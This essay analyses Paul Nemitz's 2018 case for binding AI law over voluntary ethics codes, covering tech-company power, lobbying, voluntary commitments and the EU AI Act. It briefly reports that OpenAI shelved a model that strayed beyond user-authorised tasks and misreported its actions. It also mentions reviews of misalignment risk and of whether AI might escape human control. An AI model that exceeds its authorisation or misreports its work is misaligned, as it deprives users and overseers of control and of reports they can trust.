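# Paul Nemitz's argument for binding AI law: "democracy, rule of law and human rights by design"

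## The 2018 paper and its case about the power of technology companies

*Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018) is an opinion piece by Paul Nemitz, a German lawyer who was then Principal Adviser in the European Commission's justice department. *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published it that October in a theme issue on the governance of AI. Nemitz argues that AI needs democratically made, enforceable law, that companies' voluntary commitments cannot replace it, and that developers should build "rule of law, democracy and human rights by design" into AI from the start. He had presented the idea to an industry audience in New York in May, in the talk *Democracy, human rights, and the rule of law by design* (2018). FEPS, a Brussels think tank close to Europe's social democrats, later published a shorter version of his analysis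 of corporate power, *No reason for AI and GAFAM to escape democratic oversight* (2019).

Nemitz wrote in a personal capacity, but he had direct experience of the subject as lead Director for the reform that produced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. According to his profile at Tech Policy Press, *Paul Nemitz*, he also led the negotiations on the EU-US Privacy Shield, an agreement on data transfers, and retired from the Commission in 2025. He now teaches at the College of Europe in Bruges. He also takes sides in these disputes. He sits on the board of None of Your Business, a Vienna group that brings privacy complaints against technology companies, and, according to the College of Europe's page *Paul Nemitz*, on a media and internet policy committee of Germany's Social Democratic Party.

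The GDPR had applied for less than five months when the paper came out. Earlier in 2018, newspapers had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Companies, professional bodies and public committees were also publishing sets of principles for ethical AI. The roboticist Alan Winfield, whom Nemitz cites, had counted ten such sets by December 2017.

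The constitutional triad is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Nemitz treats as the core of liberal constitutions. Binding law means rules that a democratic legislature adopts and that authorities and courts can enforce. An ethics code is a published set of principles that nobody outside the organisation can enforce. Self-regulation means that an industry writes and polices its own rules.

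Nemitz does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI will come to govern core functions of society.
2. A few companies with unmatched power control its development.
3. The history of the internet shows what those companies do when law does not restrain them.
4. Matters essential to fundamental rights or to the state belong to parliament.
5. Ethics codes lack democratic legitimacy, and nobody can enforce them.

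Nemitz therefore concludes that AI needs binding law and that developers must build the law's requirements into AI systems by design. Premises 4 and 5 are constitutional claims. The other three are factual claims, and eight years of evidence bear on them.

### AI in the core functions of society

Nemitz expected AI to reach education, health, science, business, law, security, defence, political debate and democratic decision-making. He spent little time defending this forecast, but it has held up well. The Australian philosopher Seth Lazar wrote in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that machine learning and related techniques already underpin government work in criminal justice, tax auditing, public health, immigration and defence. The title is his term for computer systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining what those people may know, what they may have and what options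 they get. Lazar cites Nemitz among the scholars who turned the study of AI towards questions of power.

Lazar also argues that if software stays under the effective control of those who design or deploy it, the power belongs to them. An immigration ministry that sorts visa applications with a program it understands and controls holds the power over applicants, regardless of who sold it the program. AI could therefore come to govern core functions of society without technology companies governing them, so Nemitz needs separate grounds for thinking the companies are the problem.

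### Four sources of power

He finds those grounds in five corporations: Google, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. He calls them the "frightful five", a label borrowed from the *New York Times* columnist Farhad Manjoo. Nemitz traces their power to four sources.

The most obvious source of the five companies' power is money. In 2018 they held the top positions in the world's stock markets. Besides lobbying, they could pay for think tanks, civil society groups, journalism training and academic research, where public opinion about technology is formed in a democracy. They also bought up AI start-ups.

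The companies also control the infrastructure of public debate. Nemitz writes that no candidate could do without their services, which were becoming the main source of political information for many younger citizens. Advertising had once paid for newspapers, but Google and Facebook were taking more than 80% of new advertising revenue, so the press was losing income to companies it was supposed to scrutinise.

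Profiling individuals gives the companies another kind of power. They record what people do online and offline, infer what those people are like, and make the results available for advertising, surveillance and election campaigns.

Finally, the companies dominate AI development. They publish part of their basic research, but the expensive work of turning research into products happens out of public view, with resources that exceed what many countries publicly spend on similar research.

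Nemitz insists on looking at all four together. He explicitly connects them by arguing that companies that already dominate profiling and the distribution of information will use AI to strengthen that position and extend it into new fields. Other connections can be inferred. Profiles make advertising more valuable, advertising pays for AI research, and money and influence over public debate help a company resist laws that might interrupt this process. Competition authorities look at market shares and data protection authorities look at personal data, so each examines only part of this concentration of power. This is why Nemitz treats it as a problem for the constitution as well as for markets.

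The five are less alike than the label suggests. The advertising figure concerns two of them. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so profiling for profit describes Facebook's business far better than Apple's. The five have not always wanted the same laws either. Nemitz notes that Microsoft called for AI legislation in January 2018. His explanation is that large companies are well placed to influence the content of a law, and that common rules keep free-riding competitors in check. His March 2026 lecture slides, *AI and Democracy*, list Meta and Microsoft among the main beneficiaries so far of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that makes the largest platforms open themselves to competitors. The law also binds both companies as platforms, but each gains when it forces open a rival's product.

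Companies can compete for customers and still agree that they want fewer obligations, so none of this refutes the premise. But it does affect the remedy, because rivalry among the companies checks their power, and a legislature can use that rivalry.

### The record of the "lawless internet"

Nemitz begins his case about the companies' conduct with ideas about law and the internet. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, an American lyricist and internet activist, issued "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", which told governments they had no sovereignty online. At about the same time, the legal scholars David Johnson and David Post argued that national law should defer to rules that internet users made for themselves, so long as these did not harm the vital interests of outsiders. Nemitz also points to the business-school enthusiasm for "disruption", which he thinks came to excuse disrupting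 the law as well. This is thin evidence about the five companies, because Barlow spoke for no corporation and neither Google nor Facebook existed in 1996. Barlow also qualified his position ten years later, as Nemitz acknowledges in a footnote.

The cases are better evidence. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information when it sought approval to buy WhatsApp, but let the merger stand. Facebook had told officials in 2014 that it could not reliably match users' accounts across the two services automatically. The Commission later found that this was already technically possible at the time.

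The Apple case is more complicated than Nemitz makes it. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2020, two years after Nemitz cited it, but the Court of Justice reinstated it in a final ruling in September 2024, so his example still stands. The unlawful act was Ireland's, though, because the case concerned illegal state aid. Ireland wanted Apple's business and had helped the company avoid tax, and it fought the order alongside Apple.

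Nemitz gives most space to *Google Spain*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2014. A Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, wanted Google to stop showing links to old newspaper notices about his debts when people searched for his name. Google raised two defences that matter here:

- EU data protection law did not apply, because the American parent company ran the search engine and the Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising.
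- A search engine does not "process" personal data in the legal sense, because it indexes whatever it finds without picking out personal information.

The Court rejected both arguments. It held that EU law applied to the search engine because the search engine was inseparable from Google's Spanish advertising business. It also held that finding, indexing and ranking pages counted as processing, and that Google was responsible for this processing because it decided why and how it was done.

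Nemitz reads the second defence as a claim that automation should relieve a company of responsibility, and he speculates that Google may have wanted a precedent for future AI systems. He calls the judgment the leading case against any attempt to separate an autonomous program's behaviour from those who created it and put it into business. That is a broad claim to rest on a ruling about the EU's 1995 data protection directive. The judges interpreted the directive's terms and did not decide who pays when an autonomous system injures somebody, or who is responsible for one that uses no personal data. Nemitz in effect concedes this later in the paper, where he leaves open whether existing liability law can deal with AI that develops autonomously. The case establishes the narrower rule that, under data protection law, a company cannot disown a result merely because an algorithm selected it.

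The word "lawless" is also questionable, because in each of these cases law existed and an authority or a court applied it. The record looks more like powerful companies testing how far old law reached and how strictly anyone would enforce it. Nemitz could reply that the rulings came late, since the Apple dispute took eight years from decision to final judgment and the market had settled long before it ended. That is fair, but it supports faster enforcement at least as much as new legislation. In his paper, Nemitz also mentions Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which is a counterexample to the idea that regulation produces good conduct, because every car model needs official approval before sale.

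### What Cambridge Analytica can prove

Nemitz's most serious charge in the paper is that an internet without constitutional limits put democracy in danger. His main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which he calls a "wake-up call." He also connects the platforms with the rise of populists, who in his view used advertising techniques built for profit to spread political propaganda.

Many people still take the effect on voters for granted. In *Defending democracy* (2026), written for the International Bar Association, Alice Johnson states that the scandal exposed social media as a powerful tool for manipulating voters in the 2016 US election. She cites no measurement of how many votes the manipulation changed. She also credits the scandal with bringing about the GDPR, which the EU had adopted two years before the story broke.

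Research on campaigns gives reason to doubt that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles worked. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. The experiments did not test the profiles, so the finding does not settle whether they worked, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say they did.

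Lazar supplies the best argument on the other side. If a company can shift each voter's choice by a fraction of one per cent in a country evenly divided between two parties, its power over any single voter is negligible, but its power over the result may be large. An effect this small would also be very hard to detect in an experiment, so the lack of a measured effect is less reassuring than it looks. But an effect that nobody can detect is an odd basis for a factual premise, and Nemitz does better to rest his case on other grounds. The Cambridge Analytica scandal does show that an outside firm could take millions of people's data through Facebook without their agreement and that Facebook failed to prevent it, which supports his complaint about responsibility. His point about newspapers and advertising money does not depend on the scandal.

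### The AI industry in 2026

Nemitz assumed that the companies that dominated the internet would dominate AI. On the face of it, he was wrong about who would lead. In June 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* placed Anthropic at the front of the AI race, ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, and treated Google as most likely to catch up. Of these four companies, only Google was on his list.

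Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% once Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and Amazon could raise its share to 23.8% by converting the loan notes it still holds. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip and cloud suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI.

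Computing contracts tie the companies together more closely than shareholdings do. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and that cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a review of the company's stock-market filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

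Anthropic depends on Amazon's chips, so Amazon could cause it serious difficulty, but Amazon does not control Anthropic and cannot dismiss its management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, a separate trust elects most of the directors, and the strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

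The premise needs revising but still holds in part. A small group of companies still controls the development of advanced AI, but the group is different and more interconnected than in 2018, and chips have become a source of power in their own right. Nemitz has adjusted his analysis, and his 2026 slides single out Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI and whose CUDA software works fully only on those chips. The change weakens his claim that the four powers go together. Anthropic, for example, has money and leading AI, but no social network and no advertising business that takes revenue from newspapers. Chatbots may fill part of that gap, since people now ask them about politics and much else, and Lazar already counts ChatGPT and Claude among the systems that exercise power over their users.

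### Lobbying in Brussels

The power of money is the easiest of the four to quantify. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) adds up the budgets of organisations that declare at least €1 million a year for lobbying the EU. The 23 technology companies and associations among them declared a total of €73 million, nearly 58% more than in 2020. Meta declared more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. The total for the whole digital industry, including smaller spenders, rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

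Technology companies declared the most lobbying spending of the sectors compared, but not by a wide margin. Finance companies declared €66.75 million and energy companies €52 million. The companies report these figures themselves, and LobbyControl, which campaigns for tighter lobbying rules, says the EU's register is full of inaccurate data.

Access does not closely follow spending either. Google declared spending only about €4.5 million, according to *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, Kitson's (2026) summary of a *Financial Times* analysis, yet it had the most meetings. Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, gives the newspaper's count since the 2024 European election as 302 meetings for Google, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, each more than any single European company. Kitson also lists two newer companies, OpenAI and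 Anthropic, among the American companies that met the Commission most often between 2025 and September 2026.

### From pincer to alliance

In 2018 Nemitz described democracy as caught in a pincer, with technology on one side and populists and dictators on the other. The populists profited from the platforms, but he did not say that the two sides were working together. By March 2026 he was describing "Autocrats in Alliance with Tech Oligarchs" in his slides for a lecture in Vienna, *AI and Democracy*. He named Trump, Putin, Xi and European right-wing politicians including Viktor Orbán, Marine Le Pen and Giorgia Meloni as people who want to replace democracy with authoritarian rule. He wrote that technology owners support them for mutual benefit.

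There is some evidence for this in the case of the United States. LobbyControl reports that the Meta lobbyist Joel Kaplan announced in February 2025 that the company would turn to Trump whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. LobbyControl also reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen stepped in to postpone a €1 billion fine against Google in March 2026, reportedly for fear of American retaliation. According to the International Bar Association, the US government imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, after the EU fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million. Campaigners also allege that Meta and Google lobbied through far-right politicians in Europe. In *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, the Business and Human Rights Centre invited the companies to respond.

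This evidence all concerns American companies, one American administration and their shared dislike of European regulation. Exporters have long asked their governments to fight foreign rules, and a company can do so without wanting to end democracy. The slides contain no comparable evidence about Putin or Xi, and Meloni is a poor example, since Italy passed a national AI law under her government in 2025. The better-documented part of the claim is still a problem for Nemitz's own remedy. If the US government can delay an EU fine, adopting a binding law is not enough, because the companies' power extends to the enforcement on which his preference for law depends.

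## Why ethics codes and self-regulation cannot replace law, and the objections

Nemitz would object to corporate rules for AI even if the companies behaved well. Premises 4 and 5 concern who has the right to decide on those rules, and he bases his answer on constitutional law.

### The principle of essentiality

Under the principle of essentiality, parliament must legislate on any matter that is essential because it concerns fundamental rights or is important to the state. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed this rule in the 1970s. In 1972, in a case about a letter that prison officials had stopped, it held that officials needed a statute, not just internal rules, to restrict prisoners' rights. In 1978, in a case about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar, it held that only the legislature could make the basic decision for or against nuclear power. It also allowed the legislature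 to require precautions according to "the state of science and technology", a standard that changes as knowledge improves.

Kalkar is probably the closest precedent for Nemitz's argument, but he does not mention it. He instead cites newer cases from outside Germany, such as the English High Court's 2016 ruling that the government could not start Brexit without Parliament. He also cites *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications.

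These cases limit what the state may do without a proper basis in legislation. A company that writes an ethics code exercises no public power, so the essentiality principle does not obviously apply to it. Nemitz needs the further, unstated premise that when companies' systems affect people's rights on a large scale, leaving the companies alone is itself an essential decision, which parliament should make openly. That is plausible, and German law does recognise a duty of the state to protect people's rights against private parties, but legislatures have wide discretion in how they fulfil it. The essentiality principle gives stronger support to parliament's claim to decide whether and how to regulate AI than to any particular law.

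When a problem touches on rights or important state interests, Nemitz first asks whether existing law deals with it adequately, so he does not call for a new law on every essential question. Where AI processes personal data, he thinks the GDPR is enough, and he is optimistic about EU law on discrimination and consumer protection. But in 2018 no law ensured that people in a political debate would know whether they were arguing with a human or a program, so he wanted a new one that included duties for the platforms hosting the debate.

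In the examples, the choice is mostly between applying existing law and writing new law. Little is left for ethics alone, because almost any important use of AI affects somebody's privacy, equality or freedom of speech. Nemitz would not see that as a flaw, but it means the principle rarely gives a legislature a reason not to act.

### Legitimacy and enforcement

Nemitz argues that ethics codes lack democratic legitimacy, because the people who write them do not answer to voters, and that no authority or court can enforce them against a company that stops following them. He also argues that enforceable rules steer innovation towards the public interest, and gives building codes, safety approval for cars and compulsory seat belts as precedents. He credits seat-belt laws with halving traffic deaths but cites no source.

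Companies have since shown how easily they can withdraw a promise. Google pledged in its AI principles of June 2018 not to work on weapons, then removed the pledge in February 2025. Anthropic's case is more contested. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility. He may be right, but nobody outside the company had a vote on it. Legislatures also change their rules, as the EU did when it postponed parts of the AI Act, but they must follow a public procedure.

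### Ethics washing and the EU's 2019 guidelines

Nemitz also charges that companies began financing work on AI ethics to appear well-intentioned while delaying law, which he calls "a move of genius". Using ethics initiatives to avoid or delay binding rules is known as ethics washing. He names no initiative and offers no evidence of intent, although a footnote cites a 2018 essay on the subject by the researcher Ben Wagner. He also accepts that many people in these companies mean well. As a modest remedy, he proposes that anyone who takes part in the debate should disclose money or other benefits from interested companies.

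Companies did fund work on AI ethics. In January 2019, for example, Facebook promised $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. But such funding does not prove that anyone postponed a law because of it.

The EU's own ethics guidelines are a better test. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, many of them from industry, who published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines were voluntary and set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability.

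One of the experts, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, promptly called the guidelines ethics washing in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. The group had asked him to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, industry representatives fought the idea, and the published text included only critical concerns. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time. The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, another member, welcomed them in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

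The guidelines did not prevent a law, and on balance they seem to have prepared for one more than they delayed it. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines, and the Act's preamble cites their seven principles. Nobody can know whether the proposal would have come sooner without them, but Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, only three months after the guidelines.

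Metzinger's complaint about the content is more persuasive. The red line on social scoring became binding only through legislation, which supports Nemitz's view of the limits of voluntary codes. The red line on autonomous weapons did not become EU law, because the AI Act exempts military uses.

### What ethics is still for

Nemitz leaves ethics with two tasks. It can prepare the content of future laws, as the 2019 guidelines did, and it can guide companies that want to do more than the law requires. He adds that a company's internal ethics must include full compliance with the law.

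Floridi developed this second task into a theory in the same journal issue. He distinguished "hard ethics", which people use to make or challenge laws, from "soft ethics", which concerns what an organisation should do beyond complying with them. For example, a chatbot that encourages lonely users to talk to it for hours may well be legal, but the company still has to decide whether to build it. No legislature can foresee all such choices, and even the GDPR leaves gaps that organisations must fill with their own judgement.

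Floridi argued that soft ethics works only where the law is already broadly good. He thought the EU met that condition, largely because of the GDPR. Nemitz agreed about personal data, but much of what AI might do in 2018 had no specific law for ethics to go beyond. So they disagreed more about how much law was already in place than about the value of ethics.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti made a different criticism in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agreed that companies misuse the language of ethics to avoid regulation, but warned that critics who dismiss ethics altogether for that reason accept the companies' shallow version of it. People need moral philosophy, as a way of examining reasons, to judge laws as well as companies, since powerful interests can distort laws too.

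Nemitz is not an "ethics basher" in her sense, because he calls ethics a good thing. Still, her warning exposes a weakness in his paper. He describes legislative compromise as "the noblest expression of democracy" but gives little guidance on recognising a bad compromise beyond checking whether it is constitutional, and a constitutional law can still be unwise or unfair.

### The record of voluntary commitments

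In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight commitments on AI, covering areas such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how well the 16 companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each one. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

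The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple scored 13.3%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing safety information with the government. But every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives, since capabilities help sell a product.

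A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some high scores are equally doubtful. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produced them. The study also cannot show that a law would have worked better, because it has no comparison group. Its best evidence for Nemitz is that 16 companies made public promises to a government and nobody set up a way to check whether they kept them.

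METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the report's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

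The terms of the review matter as much as its findings. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. METR got much more access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

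Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting criticism and letting METR publish it. But the public depends on the company's permission to see it. A regulator with legal powers could demand the same evidence and act on it, even if it had to keep trade secrets confidential.

The best recent evidence for self-regulation comes from OpenAI, which in September 2026 cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, explained that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within the tasks users had authorised and at reporting what it had done. OpenAI gave up a product launch in a competitive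 market because of its own tests, which a simple theory of ethics washing would not predict.

OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant, so outsiders cannot tell how consistently it applies the standard. This was not pure self-regulation either, because the AI Act and California's SB 53 already imposed duties on developers of the most advanced models by then. The possibility of legal trouble may have influenced the decision.

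Nick Clegg, Meta's former president of global affairs, now thinks that AI companies cannot keep assessing themselves. He told a conference in Amsterdam that "marking your own homework" will not go on for another 10 or 20 years, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*. He wants baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for all companies, though not necessarily tests before release. He also complained that AI concentrates power in very few hands, which is close to Nemitz's second premise.

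### Three objections to law

Opponents of AI legislation usually object that law is too slow, too imprecise or too inflexible. Nemitz replies that companies made the same arguments against EU data protection law, before the first directive in 1995 and again during the GDPR negotiations from 2012 to 2016.

Nemitz answers the complaint that law is too slow by saying that legislators can write technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or effects without naming a technology. The GDPR, for example, covers any information about an identifiable person. In 2018, Facebook researchers had just published a tool that maps images of people onto some 5,000 points of the human body. Nemitz expected such tools to make people recognisable from behind by their shape and movement. A photograph that shows no face would then become personal data, and the GDPR would apply without amendment.

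*Google Spain* supports this reply, because the judges applied the old directive to a search engine that its drafters could not have known. But the case also shows that this method can be slow, since Google had been operating for about 16 years by the time of the ruling.

Nemitz argues that the demand for precise laws reflects an engineer's misunderstanding of law. Computer code needs exact instructions because a machine executes it, but people apply laws, and judges interpret them in disputes. Laws are also vague in places because legislators have to compromise. The GDPR's negotiators faced nearly 4,000 proposed amendments, and Nemitz regards the resulting text as a democratic achievement.

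Nemitz gives much the same answer on flexibility, arguing that courts and authorities can adapt general rules to new cases. He adds that lobbyists attacked drafts of the GDPR as both too uncertain and too prescriptive, which he takes as proof that they wanted no law. This is unfair as a general argument, because a long law can be vague in one article and rigid in another, and different lobbyists may have different complaints.

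These replies are also in tension with the principle of essentiality. If parliament must decide essential matters itself, it cannot leave too many of them to judges. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, which Nemitz cites in support, the Court objected that the legislature had not set clear and precise limits. The Kalkar ruling suggests that parliament can resolve this tension by making the basic decision itself and tying the details to the current state of science.

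For advanced AI, however, that science hardly exists yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could confirm or refute. A judge would therefore have little basis for deciding whether a developer had taken adequate precautions. This is a much stronger version of the imprecision objection than the one Nemitz answers. But it applies equally to voluntary commitments, and a law can at least compel companies to disclose the evidence from which a science could develop.

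### ChatGPT and the AI Act

The AI Act soon tested Nemitz's confidence in technology-neutral law. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission tried to define AI broadly enough to cover future techniques, but it regulated systems mainly by their intended purpose, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no single intended purpose. If a company built and sold a hiring tool based on another developer's model, most of the duties would fall on that company, even though only the developer knew how the model was trained.

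EU governments had noticed the gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT's success made closing it urgent. In June 2023, Parliament added duties for developers of models like the one behind ChatGPT to its negotiating position. That November, France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" of these models through codes of conduct. The negotiators rejected that proposal in December and agreed on binding rules, with extra duties for the most powerful models.

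Clegg calls the outcome a "dog's dinner". He says legislators retrofitted a law that the Commission had designed before ChatGPT, when they should have paused to ask whether they needed a different one. He also complains that many separate data protection authorities, 17 of them in Germany alone, apply the GDPR to a technology it was not written for. Clegg is not neutral, because he was working for Meta when he warned members of the European Parliament about the changes and now works for an investment firm. But his account of the order of events is broadly right.

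The episode weakens Nemitz's reply but does not refute it. Neutral wording protected the Act against new techniques, but not against a change in how the industry was organised. The Act's drafters had assumed that one company would design a system for one use. Still, legislators added the missing rules within about a year of ChatGPT's release, which is not very slow. They were also lucky that the bill was still under negotiation. If the EU had adopted it in 2022, it would have needed to amend a new law.

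### Who shapes binding law

A harder problem for Nemitz is that large companies can influence legislation and may benefit from it. He partly concedes this when explaining Microsoft's call for AI legislation, saying that binding law can also keep "new market entrants in check". He presents this as a reason for those companies to accept regulation, but it is a serious drawback for anyone worried about concentrated power.

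The GDPR provides some evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect in advertising, where Google and Facebook were already strongest, persisted.

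AI companies now also draft laws themselves. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law on AI. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. At the state level, though, Amodei points out that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed.

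None of this favors self-regulation, because companies have even more influence over codes they write alone. When they lobby a parliament, they at least face opponents, and voters can punish legislators who give in. But Nemitz still cannot treat a law's democratic origin as enough. Legislators also need to limit the burden on small companies and find expert advice the largest companies have not paid for. Nemitz touches on the second point in a footnote, where he calls for more public funding of universities to protect them from capture by private interests.

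## What "democracy, rule of law and human rights by design" would require

By "by design", Nemitz means that the law should require developers to take legal and constitutional requirements into account from the first stage of developing a system. He asks programmers to consider how a program could affect democracy, fundamental rights and the rule of law. They must then make sure that it respects all three and, ideally, strengthens them. He compares them to architects, who have to think about the building code from their first sketch.

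### Related ideas

The GDPR already contains a narrower duty of this kind, called data protection by design and by default. An organisation must build safeguards into its systems when it decides how to process personal data, and the default settings must limit processing to what each purpose requires. This duty is binding, but it applies only to personal data. Nemitz's duty would also cover a program that directs police patrols using crime totals for each street, which might process no personal data but would still affect how the police treat whole neighbourhoods.

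Ethics by design asks developers to build in values such as fairness and transparency. The legal scholar Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, notes that European Commission guidance from 2021 breaks this into 63 tasks. He objects that the approach is voluntary and gives nobody the authority to resolve conflicts between values. For example, techniques that protect the privacy of people in a model's training data can make the model less fair to minorities.

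Nemitz's idea most closely resembles "legal protection by design", a term coined by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. COHUBICOL, her research project on computational law, defines it in *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity* as building the protection of fundamental rights, and the checks and balances of the rule of law, into the technology a society relies on. Democratic legislation must supply the content, and people must be able to contest the results. Hildebrandt distinguishes this from "legal by design", in which developers translate legal rules into code so that compliance becomes automatic. She opposes such automation because she thinks a norm that nobody can challenge in court is no longer law.

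Moraes illustrates the difference with an imaginary system that helps officials decide who gets social benefits. Under ethics by design, the developers might use bias tests and an internal review board. Legal protection by design would also require logs and audit trails, so that a regulator or court could reconstruct a disputed decision and overrule it.

He bases the example on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk-scoring system treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud and tens of thousands of families suffered. But the scandal also shows the danger of relying too much on law, because an audit trail is useful only if somebody with power is willing to act on it. The Netherlands had data protection law and independent courts throughout, yet its highest administrative court upheld the authority's harsh repayment demands until 2019.

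### Testing AI as a law

Nemitz expects AI to make or prepare decisions that people used to make according to rules. A program that does this contains rules and applies them, so he concludes that AI "must always be treated like the law itself". Courts can test whether a statute respects fundamental rights, fits with existing law, is clear enough and is proportionate to its purpose, and whether the legislature adopted it through a legitimate procedure. Nemitz wants AI that applies rules to people to pass the same tests.

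Suppose a city's software ranks applicants for social housing and deducts points for every recent change of address. If the city council had adopted that as a written rule, a court could ask whether the rule discriminates against people who have fled domestic violence, and whether the council had the power to adopt it. A court may never ask those questions about the same rule in software, although it has the same effect on applicants.

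The analogy works best for public authorities. No legislature votes on how a shopping site ranks its products, and few people think one should. For private companies, the demand for a legitimate procedure can only mean that they obey laws adopted by a parliament. The demand for clarity is also hard to apply to machine learning, because a trained model may contain billions of numbers and no readable rule. A court would have to examine how the model behaves and why someone chose to use it.

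### Existing law and three routes to new principles

Nemitz reviewed existing law and concluded that personal data needed no new law but that machines in political debate did. He left open whether the rules on civil liability, which determine who pays when AI causes damage, needed to change, because a Commission expert group was about to study them. The group reported in 2019 that existing rules gave victims basic protection but had gaps. The EU explicitly extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, and the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

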